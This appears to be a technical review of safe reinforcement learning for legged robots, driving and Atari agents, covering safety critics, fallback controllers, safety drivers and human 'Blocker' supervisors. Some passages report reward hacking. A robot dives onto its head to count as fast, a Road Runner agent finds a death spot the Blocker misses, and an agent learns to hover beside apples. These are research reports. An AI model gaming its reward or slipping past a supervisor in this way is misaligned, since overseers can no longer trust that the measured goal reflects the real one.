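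In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) train a second network, called a safety critic, on a record of past steps. The critic estimates the probability that an action will eventually lead to a catastrophic failure, such as a robot arm knocking over the block it is pushing. It needs only a signal that a failure has happened, not a map or a list of dangerous states.

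With little data, the critic could easily miss a danger, so its training biases it towards caution. Training raises the critic's estimates of danger for actions that the current policy favours and lowers them for actions in the recorded data. An action that the policy favours but the robot has seldom tried therefore gets a higher estimate than it would from the data alone.

Before each step the policy proposes an action, and the robot carries it out only if the critic's estimate is at most

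$$\epsilon=(1-\gamma)(\chi-F)$$

where $\chi$ is the acceptable failure rate per attempt and $F$ is the rate in the previous batch. Otherwise the policy proposes another, up to 100 times. With $\gamma=0.99$, an acceptable rate of 3% and a recent rate of 1%, the threshold is 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002. If the recent rate was 5%, the threshold is negative and no probability can pass. The robot then takes the least dangerous of the 100 proposals.

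Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested this on five simulated tasks, including two in which a small vehicle had to avoid traps and two in which an arm pushed a block. The method reduced catastrophic failures by up to half compared with earlier safe exploration methods, and earned about as much reward or more. But quite a few failures still occurred even when they set the acceptable rate to zero. The critic starts with no examples of failure, and it took about 500 attempts for the failure rate to drop below the chosen threshold. They write that zero failures is impossible when there is only a failure signal to learn from.

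They also prove an upper bound on the failure rate after every update, but the bound is too loose to be useful with the settings they chose. It contains the term

$$\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $\delta$ limits the size of each update and $\epsilon_C$ measures how much the new policy's choices could change the risk. They used $\delta=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.99$, and the only general limit they give for $\epsilon_C$ is 2. At that value the term is about 2,800, while a probability can't exceed 1. The critic's deliberate pessimism reduces the bound, but by nowhere near enough, because they cap its estimates at 1. The case for the method therefore rests on the experiments, all of them in simulation.

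### Starting with a policy that is already safe

A robot can avoid the critic's early mistakes if it starts with a policy that already works. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) start with a cautious policy from a simulator or recorded data. This policy can be slow or clumsy as long as it stays within the cost limit. Their algorithm, SOOPER, falls back on it while training a less cautious one.

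SOOPER trains several neural networks to predict the effects of the robot's actions. Where their predictions disagree, it treats the situation as unfamiliar. Before each step, it makes a pessimistic estimate of the future cost if the robot takes the proposed action and then switches to the fallback policy. If that estimate plus the cost so far reaches the limit, the fallback policy takes over immediately.

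Suppose the limit is 25, and the robot has already used 12 and is predicted to use 8 more. Leaving out discounting, the total is 20, so the new policy may continue. In an unfamiliar place, SOOPER might add 6 for uncertainty. That would bring the total to 26, so the fallback policy would take control.

The new policy trains inside the learned model, where accidents do no harm. A training run ends wherever the fallback policy would have taken over, and the new policy receives a pessimistic estimate of the reward that the fallback policy would have earned from there. The new policy can therefore increase its reward by finding better routes that are safe enough to avoid an intervention. A bonus for unfamiliar situations encourages it to collect data that make the model more certain, which lets it keep control for longer.

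Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the robot stays within the limit in every round of training. The proof assumes that the robot's movements are smooth to a known degree, that the model's margins of error are correct, and that the fallback policy meets the limit in every version of the world the engineers consider plausible. If the real floor is more slippery than in any of those versions, the guarantee does not apply. The guarantee also covers only the average discounted cost, so rare bad attempts are still possible.

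In five simulated tasks, SOOPER started with a fallback policy trained under slightly different physics. It stayed within the limit throughout training on all five, and earned at least as much reward as any rival that also stayed within the limit. In another test, the fallback policy learned from 2 million recorded steps of Point's goal task, and SOOPER again improved on it without exceeding the limit. The accident count did not include any accidents in those recordings.

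The most interesting test used a real remote-controlled race car, which had to reach a goal behind three tyres while making 60 decisions a second. Its fallback policy came from a simulator, and the rest of the learning took place on the car. In five repetitions, the car ended up earning roughly twice as much reward as the fallback policy, and the measured cost stayed within the limit throughout. This is evidence that the approach can work outside a simulator, although a model car driving among tyres can do little harm when it makes a mistake.

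SOOPER can avoid the critic's early failures because it starts with a safe policy that someone has supplied, just as the rover needed a safe starting cell. Producing that policy may be most of the work for a robot as hard to control as Doggo.

### What a unit of cost means

The later benchmark *GUARD* (2023) extends Safety Gym into a common platform where researchers can add their own algorithms and tasks. Researchers still use Safety Gym itself, and Wendl and colleagues chose its simplest robot for their test with recorded data.

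Ray and colleagues describe their hazards as inspired by real safety problems in robotics but not exact simulations of them. By default, every unsafe step adds 1 to the safety penalty, however hard the robot hits something. Drifting through a painted circle for 25 steps counts as much as smashing into 25 vases for one step each. The easier version of the goal task includes a vase that the robot can hit without penalty, so a policy could break it at every attempt and still have a perfect safety record.

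The limits are arbitrary too. A real robot making ten decisions a second under a limit of 25 unsafe steps per attempt could spend 90 seconds of every hour in contact with things it should avoid. In some tests with Doggo, Stooke and colleagues allowed 200, or 12 minutes of every hour. Nobody would accept either figure for a machine working next to people, so these numbers can't be used to estimate injury or damage.

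The comparisons between algorithms are more useful, because an algorithm that can't keep a simple count below a limit is unlikely to do better with a measure of real harm. But even a ranking can depend on the simulator, as CPO's different results in 2017 and 2019 show. Engineers can make the cost more realistic, for instance by basing it on the force of each impact instead of only on whether one occurred. On a real machine they also have to measure the cost with sensors, and any contact the sensors miss isn't counted.

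## Legged robots that learn to walk without falling

A legged robot that makes a mistake usually falls over, whereas a remote-controlled car can bump into a tyre and carry on. A fall may break something, and a person often has to pick the robot up before it can continue. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained a four-legged robot on its own hardware and used a fallback policy to prevent most falls. The fallback policy takes control when the robot is close to losing its balance, steadies it and then returns control to the learning policy.

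The robot was a Unitree A1, which weighs 12.7 kg and has 12 motorised joints. The learning policy chose features of the gait, such as how often the robot steps and where its feet land, and a conventional controller calculated the motor torques. That controller could already make the robot trot, so the learning policy was trained to find a more efficient gait or a more difficult one.

### When control changes hands

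The researchers first defined a trigger zone, a set of states in which the robot is near a fall but the fallback can probably still save it. The A1 enters this zone if its body is lower than 20 cm or higher than 30 cm, or if it tilts more than 15 degrees, slides sideways faster than 0.5 m/s, or rolls faster than about 29 degrees per second. They based the initial limits on a calculation of where a robot has to step to stop itself, then adjusted them on the real A1 while a random policy drove it.

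The simplest rule would give the fallback control inside the zone and the learner control outside it. But the learner would then often get control back at the very edge and immediately tip the robot over the limit again. Yang and colleagues therefore made the return stricter than the takeover:

$$a_t=\begin{cases}\text{fallback's action} & \text{if } s_t\in C\\ \text{fallback's action} & \text{if it already has control and } \hat s_{t+k}\in C \text{ for some } k\le w\\ \text{learner's action} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

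Here $C$ is the trigger zone and $\hat s_{t+k}$ is the state that an approximate model predicts after $k$ steps of the learner's actions. The model treats the robot as a single rigid body pushed by its feet and calculates the next state as $s'=As+Ba$, where $A$ and $B$ depend on the gait. Each step lasts 0.016 seconds, so the usual setting of $w=10$ gives a prediction horizon of 0.16 seconds.

Suppose the fallback has brought the tilt down from 16 degrees to 14, and the model predicts that the learner's next moves would tilt the robot at 20 degrees per second. After 0.16 seconds the tilt would be 17.2 degrees, so the fallback keeps control. Once the tilt is down to 10 degrees, the same moves would raise it only to 13.2 degrees, and the learner can resume.

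### Three skills on the real robot

The real A1 learned three skills. The policies for the first two started from scratch, and the policy for the third had already trained in simulation. The paper reports fewer than five falls for the third skill, and Yang (2022) gives the exact number in *Learning Locomotion Skills Safely in the Real World*.

| Skill | Training data (minutes) | Falls | Steps under the fallback | Result |
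|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking with less energy | 45 | 0 | 20%, falling to almost 0% | 34% less energy than the standard trot |
| "Catwalk", with left and right feet close together | 29 | 0 | 6.8% in the first update | Feet 9 cm apart, 41% closer than usual |
| Balancing on two diagonal legs | 28 | 4 | 82.5%, falling to 67.5% | Up to four jumps in a row |

Nobody had to reset the robot by hand during the first two tasks. With the algorithms that had no fallback, the robot could not complete even the ten attempts needed for one update without falling.

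Zero falls in 74 minutes of training is a good result, but the test was short. A robot that falls once every 25 minutes on average would still have about a 5% chance of getting through 74 minutes without falling. The count also excludes the earlier session in which a random policy controlled the robot while the researchers adjusted the limits.

The hardware version was simpler than the design because looking ahead took too much computation. Instead, the fallback kept control for one second each time. The researchers had also trained a neural network as a fallback, but a conventional controller tuned in simulation worked better on the real robot, possibly because it had fewer settings that could be wrong. The real-robot results are therefore evidence for the trigger zone and a trusted controller, while the evidence for looking ahead comes from simulation.

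### Earlier ways of getting back to safety

García and Fernández (2012), in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, treated unfamiliar situations as dangerous. Their learner first copies a baseline controller by storing situations with the actions the controller took in them. A new situation counts as known if it is close enough to a stored one. The learner then adds small random changes to the stored actions and keeps the changes that improve results. When the learner reaches an unknown situation, the baseline controller takes over until the learner is back in a known one.

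Larger random changes make crashes more likely. In a simulated parking task, changes with a standard deviation of 0.0009 caused no crashes, but the car did only slightly better than the baseline. At 0.09, the car found a shorter route around the other side of an obstacle, but crashed about 79 times in 500 attempts. At 0.9, it crashed more often and received less reward. A simulated helicopter showed the same trade-off. At its best crash-free setting, it lost 2.4 times as many points as it did with larger changes that occasionally made it crash.

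In Yang and colleagues' method, people define the boundary of the unsafe region. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) has the system learn both the boundary and how to get back to safety. It uses a safety critic like Bharadhwaj and colleagues' to estimate risk. When the estimate is above a threshold, a separate recovery policy, trained to choose actions that lower the estimate, acts in place of the task policy. The task policy only has to maximise reward.

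Both the critic and the recovery policy are first trained on recordings of accidents. Thananjeyan and colleagues tested the method on a real surgical robot arm, which had to bring its tip within 2 mm of a target without touching plastic obstacles. Before training, they repeatedly steered the arm towards the nearest obstacle and recorded 6,000 steps, 649 of which broke the safety rule. Many of the collisions therefore happen while people are supervising and can keep them gentle. The method would be much less attractive for teaching a robot not to fall, because people would have to make it fall to collect the recordings.

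Each method's score was its number of successes plus 1, divided by its number of violations plus 1. Recovery RL scored 2 to 20 times as high as the next best method in six simulated tasks, and three times as high on a real robot arm, where each method had three runs. In a simulated task of pulling out a block without toppling its neighbours, 1,000 recorded steps were enough to prepare Recovery RL, but it did much worse with fewer.

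### When the rescue comes too late

Yang and colleagues tested their method with different look-ahead times on a simulated catwalk and compared it with Recovery RL. Each training run had 13,600 attempts.

| Method | Look-ahead (seconds) | Falls | Uses of the fallback | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger zone only | 0 | 551 | 106,280 | 1,517 |
| With look-ahead | 0.08 | 548 | 104,532 | 1,677 |
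| With look-ahead | 0.16 | 335 | 116,155 | 1,575 |
| With look-ahead | 0.24 | 299 | 157,285 | 1,506 |
| With look-ahead | 0.32 | 204 | 194,198 | 1,433 |
| Recovery RL | none | 603 | 485,633 | 894 |

Looking 0.32 seconds ahead prevented almost two thirds of the falls, and the small loss of reward is within the variation between runs. So the rough model was accurate enough to be useful against the simulator's more detailed physics. This only partly tests whether the model is accurate when the robot is close to falling, because nobody made the model less accurate to see when the method would fail. The researchers also prove that model errors can cause only a limited loss, but the proof assumes linear movement and concerns how closely the robot follows a planned path, so it doesn't limit the number of falls.

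Widening the trigger zone was a less successful way to add caution. When the permitted sideways speed and roll rate were halved, there were 275 falls instead of 335, a difference that could be due to chance, and the reward dropped by more than half.

Recovery RL was too cautious and still fell more often than Yang and colleagues' method. On the real robot it avoided falls during the first catwalk update, but its fallback was in control for 75.6% of steps, compared with 6.8% for their method. They attribute this to Recovery RL's critic, which was trained in simulation on a policy deliberately made to fall. Recovery RL's inventors might have trained the critic better, so the comparison probably shows how hard it is to learn which states are dangerous more than how well the approach can work.

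Even a well-timed takeover fails if the fallback isn't good enough. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their fallback occasionally failed to save the robot. In simulation, the robot fell in 7.2% of attempts at two-legged balance and 9.5% of attempts at pacing, a gait in which the legs on each side move together. The fallback used a different gait, and the sudden change at each handover made a pacing robot wobble. Across the four simulated skills, their method averaged 48.6% fewer falls than the alternatives, but falling this often would be unacceptable for an expensive machine.

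Thananjeyan and colleagues checked whether the recovery policy was already in control when each violation happened. In the simulated block task, it was in control for at least 95% of violations, so the critic had detected the danger but the recovery policy could not avoid it, perhaps because the critic detected it too late. On the real arm, the recovery policy was never in control, so the critic had failed to detect the danger every time. They suggest that a person could take over where a recovery policy is hard to learn. That would help in the block task if the person had time to react, but not on the real arm, where the critic gave no warning.

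García and Fernández tested their method with worse starting policies. A simulated helicopter whose starting policy sometimes crashed had more crashes during training than one with a safe starting policy, but it eventually flew almost as well as possible. A helicopter with a very poor starting policy improved but never became good. They then tripled the random error in the parking car's steering after it had learned to copy the baseline. The car kept colliding even without deliberate exploration, although the same policy had not crashed before. A fallback that is safe under one set of conditions can therefore become unsafe when a motor wears out or the floor gets wet.

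### Learning to depend on the fallback

A fallback can also encourage the recklessness it is meant to correct. Yang and colleagues subtract 1 point for every step in which the fallback acts, but this discourages recklessness only if the penalty is large enough. Suppose a careful gait earns 1 point per step and never needs the fallback. A bold gait earns 2 points per step, and each step taken by the fallback earns 0.5 points, or −0.5 after the penalty. If the fallback acts in 20% of steps, the bold gait averages 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 1.5 points per step, so training favours it. Training favours the careful gait only if the bold one needs the fallback in more than 40% of steps.

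The learner also needs data on the steps it proposes, including those the fallback overrides. If the fallback replaces a dangerous step with a safe one, and the computer records only the safe step and its good result, the learner may keep proposing the dangerous one. Both Recovery RL and Yang and colleagues' method record the proposed step instead. When Thananjeyan and colleagues tested Recovery RL without this correction, it rarely completed the block task.

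On the real A1, the energy-saving gait ended up needing almost no rescues, which is good evidence that the learner did not come to depend on them. The result for the two-legged skill is less reassuring, because the fallback still controlled about two thirds of the steps at the end. The learner may have come to depend on the fallback, or balancing on two legs may simply be hard. Switching off the fallback after training and counting the falls would test this directly, but Yang and colleagues report no such count.

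### Robots that were allowed to fall

Preventing falls takes a good controller, sensible limits and careful tuning. It may be easier to let a light, sturdy robot fall. In *A Walk in the Park*, Smith, Kostrikov and Levine (2022) let another A1 fall as it learned. Their policy set target angles for all 12 joints 20 times a second, so it had to learn to walk from scratch.

The robot wore a protective shell and, in most of the indoor runs, trained on dense foam tiles. If it tilted more than 30 degrees, the attempt ended and a separate policy from an earlier project got it back on its feet. A person lifted and turned the robot when it was about to leave the training area. The robot began with a minute of random movement, and in all four runs on the tiles it could walk after about 20 minutes. It also learned on a foam mattress, bark mulch, a lawn and a sloping dirt trail, in roughly the same time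 on each. Earlier experiments with a simpler four-legged robot, the Minitaur, had taken up to two hours, with people resetting it by hand.

After ten minutes on the tiles, the robot was taking large steps but could not keep its balance. Five minutes later it had settled on a more cautious gait. Smith and colleagues don't report how many times it fell, so its safety record can't be compared directly with that of the robot that had a fallback.

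They did limit the danger in other ways. They let the policy move each joint only within a narrow range. Without this limit, a simulated robot learned nothing. They also changed the default pose to bend the legs more, because this led to fewer failures on the real robot. They had to correct a case of reward hacking on the real robot too. An early reward measured speed in the direction the robot's body was pointing, so the robot dived onto its head, which briefly counted as fast forward movement. They fixed this by measuring speed along the ground instead.

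In *DayDreamer*, Wu, Escontrela and colleagues (2022) made getting up part of the task. Their A1 robot started on its back, with no fallback and no separate policy to stand it up. It learned a world model from its own experience and practised mostly inside that model. It could roll over after 5 minutes, stand after about 25 and walk after an hour. The researchers then repeatedly knocked it over with a pole. This let it practise recovering from falls, which a robot that never falls in training cannot do. Within ten more minutes, it had learned to withstand light pushes and to get up quickly after hard ones.

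The result comes from a single run, and people still had to move the robot when it reached the edge of its area. In the same time, a standard algorithm called SAC (soft actor-critic) learned only to roll over, and the team had to free the robot's legs when they locked. Smith and colleagues' method was a version of SAC that made 20 updates after every step, which means much of its speed came from learning more from the same experience, including falls.

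Wu and colleagues filtered out rapid motor commands to protect the hardware, but warn that many hours of learning still cause wear and may lead to repairs. None of the three A1 papers reports repair costs, so we can't tell from them whether preventing falls is cheaper than padding the robot. For 20 minutes of learning on a 12.7 kg robot, padding seems reasonable.

### Humanoids have farther to fall

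The energy of a fall grows with weight and height. A 12.7 kg A1 dropping 25 cm releases about 31 joules. A 60 kg humanoid whose centre of mass drops 90 cm releases about 530 joules, 17 times as much, and could land on someone.

Developers of humanoid robots have mostly limited falls to simulation. *AGILE* and the Digit experiments, both from 2026, trained policies in a simulator before running them on real robots. Wendl and colleagues' race car did improve on real hardware, but it was small and did not need to balance.

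Of Yang and colleagues' skills, balancing on two legs is the most like what a humanoid does, and all four falls on hardware happened during it. When their robot started to topple, it could put its two lifted legs down and spread them outwards to catch itself. A humanoid has no spare legs, so its fallback has to recover with a well-placed step or lower the body under control. It can't cut the power, as an emergency stop on a factory arm does, because a standing humanoid would collapse.

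## A real car that learned with a safety driver on board

A car in difficulty can usually stop without falling over, and a person on board can take the wheel. In *Learning to Drive in a Day*, Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018) used a safety driver where a legged robot would have an automatic fallback. Their car learned to follow a lane by trial and error on a real road, and its reward depended on how far it drove before the driver intervened.

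The car was a Renault Twizy, a 500 kg electric two-seater, and the course was 250 m of private road. The policy received one camera's image and the car's speed and steering angle, and it set the steering and a target speed. It had no map and no measurement of its position in the lane. A 2007 project had already trained a real car to follow a line of GPS points in an area without obstacles, but it based the reward on the car's measured distance from that line.

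At each step, the reward was the car's forward speed. An attempt ended when the driver took over or the car exceeded 10 km/h. Adding up speed over time gives distance, so the return measured how far the car travelled. Without the speed limit, the car could have earned more reward by driving faster than 10 km/h.

The formula contains no penalty for an intervention, but the car stops collecting reward, as Jaeger and colleagues' simulated car did after a crash. Kendall and colleagues discounted future reward by 10% per step, so at a steady speed all future driving is worth 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10 steps of reward, and an intervention can't lower the return by more than that. If the car makes ten decisions a second, an intervention three seconds ahead lowers the return by about 4%. That may be enough for a slow car whose mistakes show within a second or two, but a faster car would gain little reward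 by braking for a distant hazard.

### Fifteen minutes of training

Kendall and colleagues chose the algorithm's settings in a simulator of country roads, then started again on the real car with random weights. During training, they added correlated noise to the commands, but limited it to keep the person on board comfortable. Larger noise exposed the algorithm to more situations, but the safety driver could more easily anticipate small noise that quickly returned to zero.

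| Policy | Training attempts | Distance driven in training (m) | Training time (minutes) | Interventions in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random commands | none | none | none | 34 |
| Driving straight ahead | none | none | none | 11 |
| Learned from camera images | 35 | 298.8 | 37 | 1 |
| Learned from compressed images | 11 | 195.5 | 15 | 0 |

When the car just drove straight ahead, the safety driver had to intervene 11 times, so the road required steering. The fastest learner used a second network to compress each image into a short code. This had made little difference in the simulator, but on the real road it reduced the number of attempts by two thirds, perhaps because real images contain more irrelevant detail.

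Its 11 attempts covered less than the length of the road, so the final run must have included stretches it had not trained on. At 10 km/h, 195.5 m takes about 70 seconds. Much of the remaining time went on updating the network, which took 25 seconds after each attempt, and on the driver returning the car to the middle of the lane. The table gives the best result for each method, so it doesn't show how often training went badly.

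### Intervention as protection and as reward

The safety driver prevents an accident and stops the reward simply by taking the wheel. The designers therefore don't need to detect lane markings or choose weights for a list of good driving habits.

The safety driver's habits become part of the reward. A driver who intervenes as soon as the car leaves the middle of the lane will produce a different policy from one who waits until a wheel touches the verge. In the simulator, Kendall and colleagues got better policies when they ended attempts cautiously.

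The safety driver also intervened for reasons unrelated to the policy, commonly because another driver wanted to use the road. These interventions could have given the car a low return for driving correctly, so the system had an "undo" command that discarded the attempt and restored the network to its earlier state.

Kendall and colleagues acknowledge that as the car improves, interventions become rarer and each kilometre provides less to learn from. The car that learned from uncompressed images drove 143 m per intervention, or about 50 seconds at 10 km/h. At that speed, a car that needed help every 1,000 km would drive for 100 hours between interventions.

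The experiment left a lot untested because its setting was so limited. The car had no destination, and traffic was a reason to cancel the attempt. Kendall and colleagues warn that a car rewarded only for distance may avoid difficult manoeuvres, such as turning right in Britain. The low speed also gave the driver time to react. Random commands led to an intervention every 7.35 m, which is 2.6 seconds at 10 km/h but only half a second at 50 km/h. An untrained car could hardly learn this way at ordinary town speeds, even with an alert driver.

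### Learning from the driver's correction

Kendall and colleagues' method used the fact that the driver had intervened but ignored what the driver did next. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Learning to Mastery*, use the correction as well, and their method, H-DSAC, needs no reward function. Whenever the driver intervenes, the computer records both the driver's action and the one the policy proposed. A value network, which estimates how good each action is, then trains towards these targets:

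$$Q(s,a_{\text{driver}})\to +1 \qquad Q(s,a_{\text{policy}})\to -1 \qquad Q(s,a)\to\gamma\,Q(s',a')$$

The first two apply at interventions, and the third spreads their values to other recorded steps. (The full method also favours some variety in the actions, and estimates a range of values instead of a single number.)

Suppose the car drifts towards a kerb, the policy proposes going straight, and the driver steers left. Steering left gets a value of +1 and going straight gets −1. If $\gamma$ is 0.99 and the policy would still go straight at that point, the action one step earlier gets −0.99 and the one before it about −0.98. Training therefore also discourages the drift that led the driver to intervene. Once the policy has learned to steer left there, the same calculation gives the earlier actions positive values.

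Li and colleagues trained a vehicle on campus roads at Tianjin University, among pedestrians, cyclists and other traffic. Unlike the Twizy, it received its position in the lane, distances to obstacles, and a route with instructions such as "turn left". Training lasted 100,000 steps at ten steps per second, which is about 2.8 hours, although Li and colleagues report roughly two.

For the first 10,000 steps, the car moved almost at random and the driver intervened often. By 40,000 it drove straight, but its speed still fluctuated. Interventions rose again at around 50,000, when the researchers introduced more complicated traffic, and by 80,000 the car could finish the route alone. It also drove a second route that it had not trained on, where it passed a stationary vehicle and crossed a busy junction. These drives are evidence that the method can work on a road, but Li and colleagues don't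 report how many test runs they made, so we can't judge how reliable it is.

The simulated experiments do include collision counts, which this table lists as "cost". The last column shows how often the trained policy reached its destination in new scenes.

| Driver | Steps | Collisions | Collisions per 1,000 steps | Success in new scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, unaided | 1,000,000 | about 45,100 | 45 | 44% |
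| SAC, unaided | 1,000,000 | about 7,900 | 7.9 | 73% |
| H-DSAC, with a person intervening | 50,000 | 32 | 0.6 | 83% |
| A person driving alone | 50,000 | 23 | 0.5 | 97% |

SAC had about 250 times as many collisions as H-DSAC, but it trained for 20 times as many steps, so its collision rate per step was about 12 times as high. The total still matters to anyone planning to train a real car, because training has to continue until the car drives well. The human supervisor drove for 14,800 of H-DSAC's 50,000 steps, or 30%. H-DSAC had 32 collisions, only nine more than the supervisor had when driving alone, so the supervisor's own mistakes may account for many of them.

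### Turning takeovers into practice

A recorded intervention can also become a scene for further practice. *Learning from Mistakes* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this with TakeVLA, which improves a vision-language-action model. Such a model takes a camera image and written instructions, writes a short description of what to do and why, then outputs a path and speeds. It learns mainly by imitating good driving, which contains few emergencies.

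The "expert" that takes over in this work is a rule-based program with exact information from the CARLA simulator, although the idea comes from human interventions. It takes control for 2.5 seconds if the model fails to slow down when it should, is about to hit something or gets stuck in traffic. The system also keeps the data from the second before each takeover, and labels it with a written warning about the coming problem because there is no expert action to copy.

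A method called Scenario Dreaming then rebuilds each scene from the recorded positions of the vehicles. The model tries eight responses, each lasting two simulated seconds, while the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements. At every step, a response loses 1 point for each metre between the car and the expert's path, and 30 points if the car overlaps another vehicle. Training makes the model more likely to choose responses that score above the average of the eight. The model can therefore try swerving late or driving into the car ahead, and learn from the low score without crashing a real car.

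After three rounds of collecting takeovers and training, the share of test routes completed without a violation rose from 65% to 74%. The average time to collision increased by 12%, meaning the car kept a larger safety margin. Only part of the improvement came from the practice scenes. In the first round, the driving score rose by 3.0 points out of 100, of which the takeover recordings alone added 1.4 and Scenario Dreaming 0.5. When the researchers removed the collision penalty, time to collision fell to 7.5 seconds, below the 8.0 seconds the model had reached without any practice scenes. Training the model to stay close to the expert's path was evidently not enough to teach it to avoid other cars well.

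### Takeovers that come too late

A correction is only useful if it comes in time. In *RoG-DAgger*, Zhong, Sicking and colleagues (2026) simulated what would have happened if the same expert program had acted in the moments before a collision. A noticeable share of its plans still led to a crash, partly because it mostly braked. Their system adds evasive manoeuvres. It waits to take over until braking is no longer enough but another manoeuvre would still work, because taking over earlier would show the model fewer dangerous situations. The system improved the driving score about as much as TakeVLA did.

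Human drivers also have trouble timing their takeovers. *Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) used 11,162 recorded takeovers from production vehicles in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. Some drivers had intervened when the car's plan was reasonable, and others had waited until the car was already misbehaving. A model that copies these recordings can learn to react late too.

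The method shifts each driver's correction earlier in half-second steps. Some of the shifted paths leave the road, so a network ranks the shifted paths alongside the car's own plans, and a new path replaces the recorded one only if it ranks clearly higher. In reconstructions of real scenes, the method raised the success rate from 70.9% to 81.6%, while direct imitation reached 75.3%. The car learns by imitation rather than trial and error, but the result shows how much the timing of a safety driver's corrections can affect what a car learns.

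### A person who blocks every catastrophe

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, asked whether a person could prevent every serious mistake while a machine learned. They used three Atari games and defined one event in each as catastrophic: moving the paddle near the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting the player's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level of Road Runner.

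For about 4.5 hours, a person watched a slowed-down game, blocked every catastrophic action and substituted a safe one. The learner received a penalty for each blocked action. A network called the Blocker then learned to imitate the person's decisions and took over for the remaining 12 to 24 hours, with the game running at full speed.

Learners with supervision caused no catastrophes in Pong or Space Invaders, while those without it caused more than 10,000 in each game. The Pong Blocker also worked on other learners, including one previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone.

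When the learner was heavily penalised for catastrophes but not blocked from causing them, it mostly avoided them but never stopped entirely. Once it avoided the forbidden zone in Pong, it had few new examples of the danger, and later updates overwrote what it had learned, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Even after a policy had mastered the game, its probability of taking a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and three in ten. When Saunders and colleagues stopped the updates, the learner attempted catastrophic actions much less often. A safety driver who leaves once a car seems competent may therefore be leaving too early if the car is still learning.

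Road Runner was harder. A player who dies at the right moment can repeat part of the first level, which can earn more points than going on to the second. The first Blocker blocked the usual way of doing this. After 16 million frames, the learner discovered through exploration that it could wait in the top right corner for the Coyote to kill it, a position the Blocker apparently failed to recognise. The extra points reinforced this behaviour, and the death rate climbed almost to that of an unsupervised learner.

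The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting labelling mistakes in the Blocker's 20,000 training frames. Deaths still occurred about once every 10,000 frames with the new Blocker, compared with once every 200 frames without supervision.

A person could prevent all of these catastrophes at the last moment. In Pong, the mistake that loses a point may come hundreds of frames before the point is lost, when an observer has little reason to intervene. Driving involves both mistakes that a person can correct at the last moment and mistakes that must be caught much earlier.

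### The cost of watching

Saunders and colleagues estimate the human time needed to train a Blocker as

$$C=t\times\rho\times N$$

where $t$ is the time a person needs for each observation, $\rho$ is the number of observations for each catastrophic one, and $N$ is the number of catastrophic examples the Blocker needs. In Pong this was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or about 4.4 hours.

The ratio $\rho$ was so low because the beginner kept trying to enter the forbidden zone. Once it had learned to avoid the zone, $\rho$ rose to about 100,000. Collecting the same 120 examples from a learner that was already this careful would have taken about 110 days of continuous watching. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms and ledges to fall from, the estimate is at least a year.

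A safer learner makes fewer dangerous mistakes for its supervisor to correct, so the supervisor has to watch for longer to collect enough examples. Similarly, a better car learns less from its safety driver because the driver intervenes less often. Saunders and colleagues suggest having the learner deliberately seek out catastrophes early in training, while the person is watching, or calling the person only when the learner is close to an unfamiliar situation. The second approach requires a system that never overlooks a new danger.

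Researchers are still trying to reduce this work. *UniIntervene++* (2026) notes that current methods generally leave the operator to monitor the robot, decide when to intervene and supply the correction. Its method uses a second learning system to decide when to intervene and to supply the correction, and keeps a person as a backup. That person may still have to watch all the time unless the second system is reliable enough to run unsupervised.

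### Judging mistakes that never happened

A safety driver has to wait for the car to do something dangerous. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) describes a method called ReQueST that avoids this by having people judge imagined behaviour. The system first learns a world model and uses it to generate short sequences, and a person labels what happens in them as good, unsafe or neutral. A second network learns to predict the labels. The machine starts acting in the real environment only when the person is satisfied with those predictions, and it then plans ahead using the world model and the second network.

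Random sequences would waste the person's time, so the system searches for four kinds. Some have uncertain predicted rewards, and some look new. Others have a very high predicted reward, which can expose reward hacking before the machine acts, or a very low one, which often indicates unsafe states.

*Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (Leike and Reddy, 2019) describes an experiment in which an agent had to reach a goal without entering a trap. The agent started near the goal and far from the trap in training, but near the trap in testing. Agents trained with ReQueST never entered the trap, while agents trained with older methods did so in most runs. In these experiments, programs that supplied correct labels stood in for people, and the environments were simple.

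Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, tried the same idea with real people. The agent had to collect three apples on a simulated platform without falling off the edge. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring the platform to provide data for the world model, and judging imagined clips took another 10 hours. Training with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls than ordinary RL, which fell at least 900 times before it learned to stay on. All the falls in ReQueST's training were the contractors' mistakes. The ReQueST agent collected two apples on average, while ordinary RL collected all three.

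The contractors gave the agent higher marks the closer it was to an apple, so its best policy would have been to stand beside one forever. The researchers corrected this by adding a hand-written bonus for eating the apple.

ReQueST can only be as good as its world model, because a person can't judge a blurred or impossible clip and the agent also uses the model to plan. Collecting data for the model can be dangerous if it comes from random exploration. Rahtz and colleagues used human exploration instead, and removing every recording that contained a fall did not make the agent significantly less safe. A person can see the edge of a platform in a picture and mark the area near it as bad, so the agent can stay away without an accurate prediction of the fall. Legged robots are different because they are always close to falling when they walk, and the simulators trained without any falls misled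 their policies badly.

Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, where a safe state is very close to one in which the cup breaks. They suggest that the model might learn from dropped plastic cups, but it would then have to generalise correctly to porcelain. They left tests on real robots to future work.

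## Humanoids and robotaxis in public, and whether training caused their failures

When a humanoid kicks someone at a show or a robotaxi drives into roadworks, the public usually has only a video and perhaps a sentence from the company. Researchers studying a policy that failed in a laboratory have its reward function, its training runs and a record of every action. Many of the machines used in public run policies trained with RL, but a failure can also start in their motors, sensors or hand-written software, or with a person's command.

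### How Figure trained a humanoid to walk

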